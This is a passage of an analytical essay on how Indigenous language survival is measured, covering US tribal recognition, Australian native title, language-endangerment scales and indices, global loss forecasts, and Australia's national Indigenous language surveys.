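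Language is one of many kinds of evidence that a petitioner can use to show community. It is among the "cultural patterns", along with kinship, religious beliefs and ceremonies, that can distinguish a group from its non-Indian neighbours. These patterns must do more than symbolise an Indian identity, so a language class held once a year would not count for much. If at least half of the members keep up distinct cultural patterns, that alone proves community for the period in question. Marriage within the group is also enough, if at least half of the members have married one another, as is living together in an area where almost everyone belongs to the group.

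The river people would probably pass. Their marriages establish community and their council is good evidence of political authority, so an official could approve the petition without asking what language they speak. A group that had kept its language but scattered across distant cities, with no common leadership, could well fail. The test measures self-government and social cohesion, so counting recognised tribes would be a very poor way to count surviving languages.

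Different examiners can also reach different answers about the same people. In 1978 a federal jury in Boston considered whether the Mashpee Wampanoag of Massachusetts, who were suing for land, had been a tribe on six dates. It decided that they were a tribe in 1834 and 1842, but not in 1790, 1869, 1870 or 1976, and the land claim failed. The Interior Department reviewed the evidence under its own criteria and acknowledged the tribe in 2007. By then, the Wampanoag language had gone more than a century without native speakers, except for the first children of a revival.

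Officials have since made the test easier in some respects. Until 2015, petitioners had to trace their community and leadership back to 1789, or to first sustained contact if that came later. The 2015 rules moved the starting point to 1900, when records are better. They also allow petitioners to use the placement of local children in Indian boarding schools as evidence of community, so government records of removing a people's children can now help prove that the people existed. In January 2025 the department gave groups it had already turned down a limited way to apply again, after two federal courts had rejected its reasons for permanently barring them from reapplying. Congress can bypass the criteria, as it did in December 2025 when it extended full recognition to the Lumbee of North Carolina, who speak English and whose ancestral languages disappeared long ago.

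### Yorta Yorta and the interrupted law

Australian native title is harder to prove. Under the Native Title Act, claimants must hold rights in land under their traditional laws and customs, and those laws and customs must connect them with the land. The Yorta Yorta, whose country lies along the Murray River in Victoria and New South Wales, lodged a claim in 1994. In *Yorta Yorta v Victoria* (2002), a majority of the High Court held that the claimants' society must have continued to exist, and to acknowledge and observe its laws and customs, "substantially uninterrupted" since Britain claimed sovereignty, which for the Yorta Yorta was in 1788.

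The High Court majority reasoned that once Britain claimed sovereignty there could be only one lawmaker, so native title can consist only of rights that already existed under an older body of law. In their view, that law exists only while a society follows it. If the society stops, descendants who take the law up again from books or memory are making a new one. The majority allowed for change and for the difficulty of proving oral tradition over two centuries. But the trial judge had found that the Yorta Yorta's ancestors stopped observing their traditional law before the end of the nineteenth century, and the High Court let that finding stand.

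The trial judge in the Yorta Yorta case relied partly on an 1881 petition in which 42 Aboriginal people asked the governor of New South Wales for land to farm, explaining that settlers and the government had taken theirs. He took the petition as evidence that they had given up their traditional way of life. He also gave more weight to the memoirs of Edward Curr, a settler who had grazed sheep in the area in the 1840s, than to the oral testimony of living Yorta Yorta witnesses. Two High Court judges, Mary Gaudron and Michael Kirby, dissented. They thought that whether a community had continued depended mainly on whether there had always been people who identified themselves and one another as its members. That test is close to Spicer's idea of a people, and the Yorta Yorta would have had a strong case under it.

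The river people's claim depends here on whether they kept up their fishing and its rules, which did not matter under the tests described so far. If the elders have always decided which family may fish which stretch of the river, by rules older than 1850, the claim has a good chance, even if the witnesses explain the rules in the settlers' language. But if the government closed the fishery from 1900 to 1950, and two generations neither fished nor kept the rules, the claim probably fails, even though the people still have the marriages and council that satisfied the American criteria.

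### Who pays for the interruption

The main objection to tests of continuity is that they penalise peoples for the damage others did to them. A government that closed a people's fishery can later cite the closure as proof that their old law lapsed. In *Bodney v Bennell*, a 2008 case over Perth, an Australian appeal court said that it does not matter why a people stopped observing its laws. The tests are therefore hardest on peoples in the south-east and around the cities, where settlers came early and in large numbers. Peoples in the deserts and the far north, where settlers came later or wanted the land less, have had a much easier time in court.

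One argument for requiring some proof of continuity is that the claimants assert a right that began with earlier people. Without proof, a court could not distinguish the heirs of the river law from a neighbouring people or a recently formed association. Neighbouring Aboriginal groups often claim the same country, so an easier test could favour one Indigenous people at the expense of another, rather than of the government. In the United States, tribes have governmental powers over their members and land, which also gives officials a reason to check who is applying for recognition.

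This reply justifies requiring *some* proof, but the Australian test requires a kind that colonisation was especially likely to destroy. Proof that the community continued would distinguish heirs from strangers about as well. In 2015 the Australian Law Reform Commission recommended that Parliament amend the Act so that claimants need not show substantially uninterrupted observance, but Parliament did not do so in the following decade. The High Court's argument about sovereignty is a better defence of the present rule because it concerns which rights the common law can recognise at all. But that argument is about land, and a people can lose its title without ceasing to exist. The state of Victoria fought the Yorta Yorta's claim to the end, but has since made an agreement with them to jointly manage Barmah National Park, which is on the country they had claimed.

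## Listing and grading languages

Courts consider one people at a time, but a researcher who wants to know what share of a region's languages survived must list every language spoken there at contact and then grade each one. Both steps require judgement, so two careful researchers can agree on all the facts and still publish survival rates 20 percentage points apart.

### Lahu, Lisu and the problem of the list

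Two ways of speaking are usually counted as one language if their speakers can understand each other without lessons, a test called mutual intelligibility. But sometimes only one group understands the other. The linguist David Bradley, in a chapter of *Endangered Languages in the 21st Century*, edited by Derhemi and Moseley (2023), describes two Lahu groups in the hills of southern China and Southeast Asia. Nearly everyone who speaks Lahu Si understands Lahu Na, a common language of the area, and most can speak it. Very few Lahu Na speakers understand Lahu Si. Christian Lahu Si used to read and worship in Lahu Na, until a few pastors in Thailand started a movement for a separate script in the late 1980s. Bradley surveyed the Lahu church leaders at the time and found them split about evenly. The script is still in use, and a New Testament in it was published in 2015. Because of the separate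 script, a linguist who listed one Lahu language in 1980 might well list two today, though people speak much as they did then.

By contrast, the Lisu, more than a million people in the same region, regard themselves as one group, although their language has four main varieties whose speakers have great difficulty understanding each other when they first meet. Many Christians among them share a compromise written form that nobody speaks as a mother tongue. Lisu might count as four languages under the intelligibility test, but its speakers see it as one. Chinese officials classify about a third of the 250,000 Lipo as Lisu, although hardly anyone in either group understands the other.

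Bradley thinks that the community should decide. That is the better rule when the researcher wants to count surviving peoples, but only a living community can give an opinion. For extinct languages, the researcher has to rely on old word lists and linguists' guesses, and so judges them by a different rule from living ones.

An invented example shows why this matters. One linguist counts ten languages on an island at contact, four of which still have speakers. A second linguist lists the four dialects of one surviving language as separate languages. A third keeps the original list of surviving languages but splits one of the lost languages into four.

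| How the linguist lists the languages | At contact | Still have speakers | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| One surviving language split into four | 13 | 7 | 54% |
| One lost language split into four | 13 | 4 | 31% |

Listing one language as several can change the survival rate even when the number of speakers stays the same. Living languages are probably split this way more often than lost ones, because linguists can visit their speakers and notice how villages differ, whereas a lost language may have left only one short word list. This raises the survival rate. The rate falls when early travellers recorded one lost language under several names. A sensible precaution is to fix the list before looking at any grades, then repeat the count with the doubtful cases merged and again with them split.

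The world total of living languages depends partly on how editors compile the list. Ethnologue listed 6,909 in its 2009 edition and lists 7,170 in the current one. The total rose because the editors split some entries and added languages they had previously missed, including sign languages, and these additions outnumbered the losses.

### Languages missing from the list

*New Knowledge*, a 2013 talk by Campbell, Heaton and colleagues on the first results of the Catalogue of Endangered Languages, reported 639 languages known to have existed that have no native speakers left. The count omits the language of any people that an epidemic destroyed before the first literate visitor arrived. The list of living languages also has gaps. South America has more than 60 isolated groups, and outsiders don't know what language many of them speak.

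The standard catalogues can make language survival rates look too high. Lewis and Simons (2010) explain in *Assessing Endangerment* that Ethnologue and UNESCO both used 1950 as a convenient cut-off for languages that went out of use "fairly recently". Ethnologue omits ancient and long-extinct languages, according to a University at Albany library guide. Suppose a region had 100 languages at contact, lost 60 before 1950 and has lost ten since. A catalogue with that cut-off would list 40 languages, 30 of them living, giving a survival rate of 75%. The rate since contact is 30%. If another 10 to 30 languages disappeared unrecorded, the true rate is between 23% and 27%, and it is more honest to publish that range than a single figure.

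Even specialists can use the wrong denominator when calculating the share of languages lost. Campbell and colleagues gave the 639 lost languages as 9.2% of all languages, but they divided by about 6,909, the number of living languages. Dividing by the total of living and lost languages gives 8.5%. The error is small for the world as a whole, but in a region that had lost 60 languages and kept 40, the same method would show a loss of 150%.

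Campbell and colleagues also counted language families, which are groups of languages that descend from a common ancestor, as French and Italian descend from Latin. They counted a language with no known relatives as its own family. Of about 420 families, 100 (24%) have no speakers left in any of their languages. That is far higher than the share of individual languages lost, because a family with only one language is lost when that language is, while Indo-European would have to lose hundreds.

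Counting language families avoids one problem, because listing one language as four does not change the number of families. The count is a good measure of what linguists have lost, but it is a poor measure of whether peoples survived, because a family would still count as surviving if 49 of its 50 peoples stopped speaking their languages.

### Thirteen levels, from international to extinct

The American sociolinguist Joshua Fishman published an eight-level scale of language loss in 1991. Lewis and Simons expanded it to the 13-level Expanded Graded Intergenerational Disruption Scale (EGIDS), which Ethnologue uses for every language it lists. A higher number means a weaker language. Lewis and Simons also matched each level to one of UNESCO's six degrees of endangerment.

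| Level | Label | Who uses the language | UNESCO degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | International | People in many countries, for a broad range of purposes | Safe |
| 1 | National | A whole country's government, schools, media and workplaces | Safe |
| 2 | Regional | Local and regional media and government services | Safe |
| 3 | Trade | Insiders and outsiders, for local and regional work | Safe |
| 4 | Educational | Speakers who learn to read and write it in public schools | Safe |
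| 5 | Written | All generations in speech, and part of the community in writing | Safe |
| 6a | Vigorous | All generations in speech; children learn it as their first language | Safe |
| 6b | Threatened | All generations, but only some parents pass it on | Vulnerable |
| 7 | Shifting | Parents among themselves, but not with their children | Definitely endangered |
| 8a | Moribund | Only grandparents use it actively | Severely endangered |
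| 8b | Nearly extinct | Only grandparents or older, who seldom have the chance | Critically endangered |
| 9 | Dormant | Nobody fluently; a community keeps it as part of its identity | Extinct |
| 10 | Extinct | Nobody, and nobody identifies with it | Extinct |

An assessor can place any language by answering at most three of five questions. The first is what role the language plays. A language with only a historical role is level 10, and one that a community keeps purely as heritage is level 9. If people with different mother tongues use it to talk to each other, the assessor asks how official it is and assigns a level from 0 to 3. If it is a language of the home, the next question is whether all parents pass it on. If they do, the level is 4, 5 or 6a, depending on literacy. If they don't, the level depends on whether the youngest generation of proficient speakers is the children (6b), parents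 (7), grandparents (8a) or great-grandparents (8b). "Proficient" means able to use the language for a full social life, so a boy who understands his grandmother's stories but answers in English does not count.

The scale measures institutional use at the top and transmission between generations at the bottom. A people with no schools or writing of its own can stay at 6a indefinitely, and the step from 6a to 6b matters more than any step above it for judging whether a people's language survived. For languages being revived, Lewis and Simons reversed the last question and graded by the *oldest* generation that has regained the language.

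### UNESCO's nine factors and an index that adds up

The expert group that UNESCO convened in 2003 listed nine factors to assess. The first three are whether children learn the language, how many people speak it, and what share of the community they make up. The next three are where people are ceasing to use the language, whether they use it in new settings such as broadcasting, and what teaching materials exist. The last three are government policy, the community's own attitude and the quality of the documentation. The group advised against adding the scores together. The factors are therefore useful as a checklist for a community planning what to do, but two assessors can weigh them differently and reach different grades. The degrees in the table avoid this problem because they are based only on transmission between generations.

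Lee and Van Way (2016), in *Assessing levels of endangerment in the Catalogue of Endangered Languages*, designed an index that does add up. Their Language Endangerment Index scores four factors from 0 (safe) to 5 (critically endangered):

- *T*, transmission: 0 if everyone in the community speaks the language, 3 if some adults of child-bearing age know it but do not speak it to children, 5 if only a few elderly people speak it.
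- *N*, number of speakers: 0 for more than 100,000, then one more point for each tenfold drop, up to 5 for fewer than ten.
- *S*, speaker trends: 0 if almost the whole people speaks it and numbers are steady, 5 if only a small percentage does and the shift away is very fast.
- *D*, domains of use: 0 if people use it everywhere, including in government, 5 if they use it only for a few purposes such as ceremonies.

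Transmission counts double, so the maximum is 25 points:

LEI = (2*T* + *N* + *S* + *D*) ÷ 25

A result above 80% means critically endangered, 61–80% severely endangered, 41–60% endangered, 21–40% threatened and 1–20% vulnerable. When a factor is unknown, the assessor leaves it out of both the score and the maximum possible score. A separate certainty figure shows how much of the evidence was available, counting 40% for transmission and 20% for each other factor.

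### Domari and Neko

Domari is an Indo-European language of the Middle East and North Africa. According to Bromham's 2023 review, *Language endangerment*, it has more than a quarter of a million first-language speakers, but most of them are elderly. On EGIDS that suggests level 8a, moribund, which corresponds to severely endangered on UNESCO's scale. Scoring Domari on the index takes more judgement. It gets 4 for transmission, doubled to 8, and 0 for its large number of speakers. The Dom people number in the millions, so fewer than half speak the language, which suggests 4 for trends. If people are using Domari less even at home, it gets another 4 for domains. The total is 16 out of 25, or 64%, which is again severely endangered. But an assessor who thought that people still used it mainly at home would give 3 for domains, which would lower the result to 60%, or endangered. The published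 catalogues differ by a similar margin. Bromham reports that Glottolog, a free catalogue of languages, lists Domari as moribund, while Ethnologue lists it as endangered.

The ratings differ more for Neko. About 650 people speak it, all in one village in Papua New Guinea, and they reliably pass it on to their children. EGIDS would class it as vigorous and UNESCO would class it as safe. On the index, it scores 3 for its small number of speakers and probably 2 for domains if it has no official use, which gives 20%, or vulnerable. That is a reasonable warning, since one landslide could empty the village, but this risk is different from parents giving up a language.

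Incomplete evidence makes the index much worse. For many languages in the Catalogue, the only recorded factor is the number of speakers. On that factor alone, Neko scores three out of five, or 60%, which makes it endangered. Domari scores zero, which the Catalogue labels "at risk", the mildest grade it gives a language with missing evidence. So the index puts the two languages in the wrong order. Anyone who uses it in a survival count should drop entries with a low certainty figure, or at least report them separately.

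The catalogues sometimes contradict each other. Bahing, in Nepal, is nearly extinct in Glottolog and stable in Ethnologue. Glottolog also lists Fanagalo as extinct, though miners in southern Africa use it at work. Nobody learns Fanagalo as a first language, and Glottolog's scale puts such languages in the same class as extinct ones. Grades can also change within a single survey series, as they did in Australia's when it redefined a "strong" language. Bromham found estimates of the endangered share of the world's languages ranging from 43% to 63%.

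In *Global distribution and drivers of language extinction risk*, Amano, Sandel and colleagues (2014) classed only 25% of languages as threatened, using the criteria biologists apply to species: a small range, a small population or a rapid decline. They could measure decline for only 649 languages. Bromham's main objection is that tropical languages are usually small whether or not they are endangered, so criteria based on size confuse linguistic diversity with endangerment.

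A single grade can also hide differences within a people. Bradley gives the example of Bisu. About 1,100 of the 1,500 people who identify as Bisu can still speak the language. It is fairly healthy in two villages in Myanmar and starting to weaken in one in China. In Thailand, the only speaker from one village is elderly and has moved away, and another village has no speakers. The international system of language codes also gives the Bisu of Myanmar their own code and classifies the Bisu of China under a related language, so a list built from the codes would count Bisu as two languages and leave out the Chinese village.

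### The line between alive and lost

After languages are graded, someone has to decide which grades count as survival. The University of Amsterdam's *More than half of now living languages endangered* (2018) reports on a study that combined the three main catalogues and found that more than half of nearly 7,000 living languages were endangered. Children still spoke about 950 of the endangered languages, but a shrinking share of children were learning them. About 600 were nearly extinct, spoken only occasionally, and only by grandparents.

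If a language needs only one speaker to count as surviving, all 7,000 survive. If at least some children must be learning it, at most about 4,450 (64%) do. If it must be secure, fewer than half do. The same evidence could therefore be reported as resilience or collapse. The middle threshold is the most useful for judging whether a people's language survived contact, because it separates languages that are still being passed on to children from those that are not.

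Under the lowest threshold, a language also still counts after parents have stopped passing it on. If the youngest speakers are 60 in 2026, the last may die in the 2060s, about a century after transmission ended. Bromham, Dinnage and colleagues (2021), in *Global predictors of language endangerment and the future of linguistic diversity*, borrow the term "extinction debt" for this. Biologists use it for species that still exist but no longer have the numbers or habitat to survive.

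Researchers can allow for the delay by recording two dates for each language, when the last children to learn it were born and when its last speaker died. It also helps to compare peoples after the same number of years since contact. A people that outsiders reached in 1950 has had one lifetime to lose its language, while one they reached in 1800 has had about three. Combining both in one survival rate makes contact look less destructive than it was, because some of the recently contacted peoples are still losing their languages.

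### What goes along with endangerment

Bromham and colleagues made the most thorough attempt yet to identify which languages are in danger and why. They compiled data on 6,511 spoken languages, over 90% of the world's total, and on 51 variables that might predict a language's grade, including number of speakers, legal status, nearby roads, the country's average years of schooling, income, farmland and climate. They left out sign languages for lack of data, and included nine world languages, such as English and Mandarin, only as possible influences on the others. They used EGIDS grades, merging 1 to 6a into one "stable" level.

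The main statistical difficulty is that neighbouring and related languages are not independent cases. If one government bans forty languages from its schools, their decline is closer to one event than to forty. Bromham's later review gives the example of polysynthetic languages, which pack many units of meaning into a single word and are often in danger. Most of them are in North America, where colonial governments suppressed Indigenous languages of every kind. Some linguists have suggested that polysynthetic languages are in danger because they are complex, but an analysis that ignored this shared history would mistake the effects of suppression for effects of grammar.

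To deal with this, the team recorded how closely each pair of languages is related, how far apart the two are, and whether their territories overlap when each is extended by 100 kilometres. The model predicts a language's grade partly from the grades of the languages it is linked to in these ways. It attributes to a variable such as road density only what these links do not explain. The team chose its variables using two-thirds of the languages and tested the resulting models on the remaining third, to avoid mistaking chance patterns for real ones. It also let each variable's effect differ across 12 regions.

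The best model explained 34% of the variation in endangerment, about as much as similar models explain for species. Five variables were the main predictors worldwide. The strongest was the number of first-language speakers, with languages that had fewer speakers being more endangered. Languages were also more endangered if they had many endangered neighbours, or if they were in areas with more roads or more years of schooling. Languages that bordered on more other languages were less endangered.

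From the last result, the team concluded that contact with other languages does not in itself drive language loss. Islands and mountains, which keep people apart, did not protect languages either. This fits linguists' long-standing observation that people who live among several small languages often speak more than one and keep their own. But "contact" in the paper means having neighbours who speak another language, so the finding does not rule out contact with a colonising power as a cause of loss. The model also gives each region its own starting level, which can absorb much of the difference between Australia or North America and Africa. The team states that it had no worldwide data on massacres, the removal of children or punishment for speaking a language.

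The result for roads is harder to interpret. Income, urban growth and built-up land did not show the same worldwide pattern, so roads are not just a sign of general development. The team suggests that roads connect remote communities to towns, where people use a more widely spoken language for trade and government, and also let outsiders move in. That is plausible, but the data are also consistent with roads being densest where settlers arrived earliest and did the most damage.

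The schooling figures are national averages, so they are a poor guide to a remote Indigenous community in a rich country. Some of the same researchers did find the pattern in a community in northern Australia, where people with more years of school used less of the Indigenous language. A national policy supporting teaching in minority languages made no measurable difference, perhaps because such policies vary so much in practice. The US Bilingual Education Act of 1968, for example, treated children's first languages mainly as a means of learning English. *What is the future of the world's linguistic diversity?*, a shorter account for general readers, stresses that the result does not mean schooling is bad for speakers of minority languages.

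### The forecast for 2100

The forecast depends mostly on speakers' ages. The team combined each language's grade with data on the age structure of populations to project the number of speakers 40 and 80 years ahead. Without intervention, the team expects the rate of loss to at least triple within 40 years, and at least 1,500 languages to have no first-language speakers by 2100. About a third of those languages have little or no documentation, so later generations would have almost nothing to learn them from.

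The 1,500 seem to include languages that were already no longer spoken. By the paper's percentages, the data contained about 310 of these, and the team says only that "the majority" of the 1,500 have living speakers today. If the 1,500 do include them, the forecast is for roughly 1,200 new losses.

The team made two main assumptions, one optimistic and one pessimistic. The optimistic one is that every language now passing safely to children will go on doing so. Yindjibarndi, in Western Australia, is graded stable, but it has only 310 first-language speakers and many endangered neighbouring languages, and the model's estimate for a language like this is critically endangered. The pessimistic assumption is that nobody will step in to help. The model predicts that the language of the Alutiiq of Alaska will weaken, but they already have a revival programme.

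The forecast is about the speakers of languages, not the peoples they belong to. Bromham's review mentions the Bardi of north-western Australia, whose language lost speakers for more than a century while their population grew.

### One language every two weeks

In 2007 the Los Angeles Times article *Researchers say a language disappears every two weeks* reported a rate, still repeated today, that would mean 26 losses a year. In the talk *New knowledge* (2013), Campbell and colleagues checked this claim against the Catalogue and found that 227 languages had lost their last speakers since 1960, or about 4.3 a year, one every three months. The talk's abstract gives a lower figure of 3.5 a year, from an earlier tally of 141 languages in 40 years. By either count, the popular figure is at least six times too high for the recent past.

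The claim that a language dies every two weeks probably began as a forecast. The Rosetta Project's *New Estimates on the Rate of Global Language Loss* traces it to calculations based on Krauss's 1992 paper, such as one the linguist David Crystal published in 2000. If half of about 6,000 languages disappear within a century, the average is 30 a year, or one every 12 days. Later writers presented this as the current rate. BBC Radio 4's *Does a language die every two weeks?* found the figure in material from the United Nations and *National Geographic*, and questioned it.

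The Catalogue's rate is probably too low, since some languages die out without any linguist hearing of it. In 2013 the Catalogue had 91 languages for which some sources reported a few speakers and others none. But such cases could not easily account for the gap between the Catalogue's 4 losses a year and the popular figure of 26. Bromham and colleagues' forecast works out to an average of about one loss every three weeks between now and 2100, so the popular figure may be closer to the true rate for this century than for the last.

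More recent figures mostly update the number of endangered languages, not the rate of loss. Al Jazeera's *Where are the most endangered languages in the world?* (2026) gives the count from Ethnologue's 2025 edition as 3,193 out of 7,159, or about 45%, compared with 3,078 in the 2024 edition. The difference doesn't mean that 115 languages became endangered in a year, because grades also change when new information arrives. Lewis and Simons noticed the same problem in 2009, when Ethnologue listed 91 languages as having no known speakers for the first time. Spread over the four years since the previous edition, that is one every 16 days, very close to the popular claim, but many of the last speakers had died years earlier and the editors had only just found out.

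## The count in Australia

Australia has had four national surveys of its Indigenous languages since 2004, so the evidence for a count there is unusually good. The usual estimate is that people spoke over 250 languages, with more than 800 dialects, before the British arrived in 1788. The Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, gives these figures in *Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander cultures and languages are strong*, a page that tracks progress towards a national target. Nobody counted the languages in 1788, and "over 250" has no upper limit, so any survival rate calculated from 250 is probably a little too high.

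In 2016 the census office used a shorter list of 217 Indigenous languages, while AustLang, a research database, had a much longer list of about 1,200 names, many of them variants of one another.

### Four surveys

The Australian Institute of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Studies (AIATSIS), a government research body, ran all four surveys, the first jointly with a federation of Indigenous language groups.

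| | 2004–05 | 2014–15 | 2018–19 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 281 | 102 | 171 | 269 |
| Languages covered | 186 names | about 79 | 141 varieties | 178 |
| Languages in use | about 145 | about 120 | at least 123 | 177 |
| Strong languages | about 18 | about 13 | 14 | 45 |

None of the surveys used a random sample. The first survey received answers from 123 individuals, mostly linguists and Indigenous people, and from 56 organisations, and the federation added 102 more from interviews. AIATSIS's *National Indigenous Languages Survey Report 2005* (2005) shows that these answers alone would have put only three to six languages in the safe category, and three of the six looked doubtful, including Walmajarri, from north-western Australia.

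The researchers also used the 2001 census to compare the number of speakers under 20 with the number aged 20 to 39. The Indigenous population is young, so a healthy language should have clearly more speakers in the younger group. Warlpiri, in central Australia, had 1,264 speakers under 20 and 987 aged 20 to 39, a ratio of 1.28, which counts as strong. Walmajarri had 118 and 230, a ratio of 0.51, which counts as critically endangered. By this method 14 languages were strong. The headline figure of 18 matches neither method, so it involved some expert judgement.

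The second survey went to organisations already running language projects, and 75 of them replied. In *Community, identity, wellbeing*, Marmion, Obata and Troy (2014) used the results and earlier data to estimate that about 120 languages were still spoken. They warned that the data were limited and that the two surveys were hard to compare. The fall from 18 strong languages to 13 may therefore be real, but its size is uncertain.

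Nobody answered the third survey for Anmatyerr, Burarra or Tiwi, all of which have many speakers. According to the Office for the Arts' *National Indigenous Languages Report*, the institute also used the census and other sources to decide which languages were strong. Anmatyerr and Burarra were therefore among the 12 traditional languages on the list. The other two languages on the list, Kriol and Yumplatok, formed after 1788.

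The fourth survey had much better access to communities. Brennan (2026), in *New data tracks strength and revival of First Nations languages*, reports that 92% of the languages had a community-led response, up from 26% in the previous survey. The researchers found 177 languages in use and 45 strong ones, as well as 113 in revival and 24 with no users under 20.

### Why 45 strong languages are not a recovery

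Someone who saw only the bottom row of the table might conclude that the number of strong languages had tripled in seven years. But the definition changed. Until the third survey, a language was strong if all age groups used it, including all children, and there were fluent speakers in every age group. The fourth survey had five criteria instead:

1. More than 1,000 people use the language, at any level.
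2. Most of the language group uses it, at any level.
3. Every age group has more than 250 users.
4. More than 500 people can hold a conversation in it.
5. On average, people use it every day or almost every day in seven settings: conversation, talking to children or babies, ceremony, home, school, work and public places.

No criterion requires fluency. Suppose a group has 1,800 members. Of these, 1,200, across all ages, know at least some words and simple sentences, and 550 can hold a conversation. If they use what they know every day, the language could qualify as strong even if no child spoke it fluently, though it would not have qualified under the old definition.

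Small languages are also less likely to meet the new criteria. Mawng, from the Northern Territory, was classed as strong in the third survey, but the 2001 census recorded only about 300 speakers. With so few speakers, it would miss the first, third and fourth criteria even if every Mawng child spoke it perfectly. When a language met most but not all of the criteria, though, the institute's staff discussed it with the respondent and could still class it as strong if, for example, most people in a community of fewer than 1,000 used it.

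The unit of counting changed too. The third survey's list of strong languages counted Pitjantjatjara, Ngaanyatjarra and 12 other varieties as one Western Desert language, because their speakers can understand each other. The fourth survey counted whatever a community regarded as a language, so Pitjantjatjara and Ngaanyatjarra were separate. Similarly, Yolŋu Matha, from Arnhem Land in the far north, includes more than 20 named varieties, Bininj Kunwok includes five and Burarra three. If each variety counted separately, the 12 strong traditional languages of 2018–19 would become 52, even with no increase in the number of children learning them. Some of the 52 would be too small to qualify alone, such as Yulparija, a Western Desert variety that had about 60 speakers in 2001. Still, counting varieties separately could account for the whole rise from 14 to 45.

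The institute had good reasons to change its questions. Grey (2025), in *Australia's National Indigenous Languages Survey*, interviewed Zoe Avery, a Worimi woman who worked on the survey's design. About 150 people, 107 of them Indigenous, took part in workshops to plan it. Avery said they made clear that the number of speakers and whether children learn the language first are not the only ways to judge a language's strength. For example, some people understand a language but do not speak it because of a disability or a cultural rule, so the new survey asked about understanding too. It also asked about use in ceremony and storytelling.

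This makes the survey more useful to a community planning its next project, but less useful for measuring what has happened to languages since 1788. The Productivity Commission says the numbers of strong languages in the third and fourth surveys are not directly comparable. It has made 2025–26 the new baseline for the national target, which is a sustained increase in the number and strength of languages by 2031.

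Other figures from the two surveys are easier to compare, though the samples differ. The number of languages in revival rose from at least 31 to 113. Parents had stopped passing these languages on, and people are now learning, teaching or otherwise working to strengthen them. Better coverage must explain some of the increase, but this is the best evidence in the surveys that something has improved. The number of languages with no users under 20 fell from 60 out of 141 to 24 out of 178, perhaps partly because of the same work. But the third survey counted the people in each age group who "speak" the language, while the fourth counted "speakers/users", a term that more easily includes a child who has learned some songs at school. For 21 languages in the third survey, respondents also skipped the question about the youngest group or said they did not know.

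### Which survival rates are valid

A survival rate for Australia's languages has to use the 250 or more languages of 1788 as its denominator, and its numerator has to count languages in the same way. In the fourth survey, 177 of the 178 languages that someone answered for had users, or 99%, but nobody is likely to fill in a form about a long-lost language that has no revival.

The first three surveys come close to this. They give very different rates at different thresholds.

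| What counts as survival | Survey | Languages | Share of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone speaks it | 2004–05 | 145 | 58% |
| Anyone speaks it | 2014–15 | 120 | 48% |
| Anyone under 20 speaks it, even partly | 2018–19 | 60 | 24% |
| It is not severely or critically endangered | 2004–05 | 35 | 14% |
| All children speak it fluently | 2018–19 | 12 | 5% |

The 24% is the least certain of these rates. Its 60 languages are varieties, some of which linguists would merge, and may include Kriol and Yumplatok. But the survey also missed languages that clearly have young speakers, such as Tiwi. The 14% counts the languages left after subtracting the 110 or so that were severely or critically endangered in 2004 from the 145 still spoken. It is lower than the 24% mainly because a language with a few teenage learners can count in the third row of the table and still fall in the endangered categories.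 The strictest rate is the most certain, because its list of 12 leaves out new languages and groups dialects together, much as the estimate of 250 does.

Dividing 45 by 250 gives 18%, but this is not a valid survival rate for strong languages. Pitjantjatjara and Ngaanyatjarra can count as two languages in the 45 but would be one of the 250. The 45 can also include new languages, which nobody spoke in 1788. Dividing 177 by 250, which gives 71%, has the same faults.

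The 800 dialects do not work as a denominator either, because the dialects on the list are not necessarily the units that communities regard as languages today. Using them would give 6% for strong languages and 22% for languages in use. A valid rate would need a list of the languages that communities recognised in 1788, and there isn't one. The fourth survey's figures can be divided by each other, however. Of the 177 languages now in use, 45 (a quarter) are strong and at least 112 (63%) are in revival after a break in transmission, so at most 65 can have been passed down without a break.

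The 2016 census recorded 163 named Indigenous varieties with speakers, and the institute judged that these amounted to at least 112 languages if it merged those whose speakers understand each other. Reducing the 177 in the same proportion gives about 122, or 49% of 250, which is close to the second survey's estimate. This is only a rough check because it assumes that the two lists are split to a similar degree, but it suggests that the jump from about 120 languages to 177 comes mostly from how people counted.

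### People, and what they speak at home

Torre (2026), in *New research reveals pre-colonial Indigenous population much larger than previously thought*, reports an estimate that the Indigenous population fell by 93% after colonisation. The 2021 census counted about 810,000 Indigenous people, and the census office estimated that the count had missed another 171,000, which would make the total about 980,000. By the descendant measure, Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people as a whole have survived in large numbers, but a national total cannot show which of the peoples of 1788 have living descendants.

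Few Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people speak an Indigenous language at home. The Australian Bureau of Statistics, which runs the census, put the share at 16.4% in 1991 and 9.8% in 2016. Its *Language Statistics for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Peoples* (2022) gives 9.5% for 2021. Yet the number of speakers rose from 60,550 in 2011 to 63,754 in 2016 and 76,978 in 2021. The share fell between 2016 and 2021 because the Indigenous population grew by about 25%, while the number of speakers grew by 21%.

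A falling share of speakers does not necessarily mean that families are giving up their languages. Some of the growth in the Indigenous population comes from people who had not identified as Indigenous in earlier censuses. If most of them speak English at home, the share falls even when every speaker's child learns the language.

Changes to the census form may explain part of the rise in speakers. The Productivity Commission's *Number and age profile of the speakers* notes that in 2021 the census began asking which language a person "uses" at home, instead of "speaks", to include people who sign. The online form also gave Indigenous respondents a box to tick for an Indigenous language. Both changes could have added people who would have left the question blank in 2016. The census accepts only one language per person besides English, and does not distinguish fluent speakers from people who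 know a few words. It also missed an estimated 17.4% of the Indigenous population. If those people lived mostly in remote communities, where the languages are strongest, the true share of speakers is higher than 9.5%.

The August 2026 census will not settle this for some time. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *2026 Census product guide* (2026) schedules the first release of results for June 2027, and Capuano, in *The 2026 Census release timeline*, expects it to include language. The number of languages reported may well rise. Cross (2026) explains in *Increase in Indigenous languages counted, extra engagement in remote communities* that the bureau has added 45 Indigenous languages to the census, for a total of almost 200, so some names that earlier censuses put in a general category will now appear separately.

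### Kriol and other new languages

In 2021, the Indigenous languages that people most often reported using at home were Yumplatok, from the Torres Strait, with 7,596 users, and Kriol, from northern Australia, with 7,403. Neither language existed in 1788. Such languages began as pidgins, simplified speech that settlers and Indigenous people used with each other. Children then grew up speaking them as first languages, which had happened in the Northern Territory's Roper River valley by 1908 at the latest. Many Kriol words come from English, but Kriol has its own grammar; "found", for example, is *bin faindim*.

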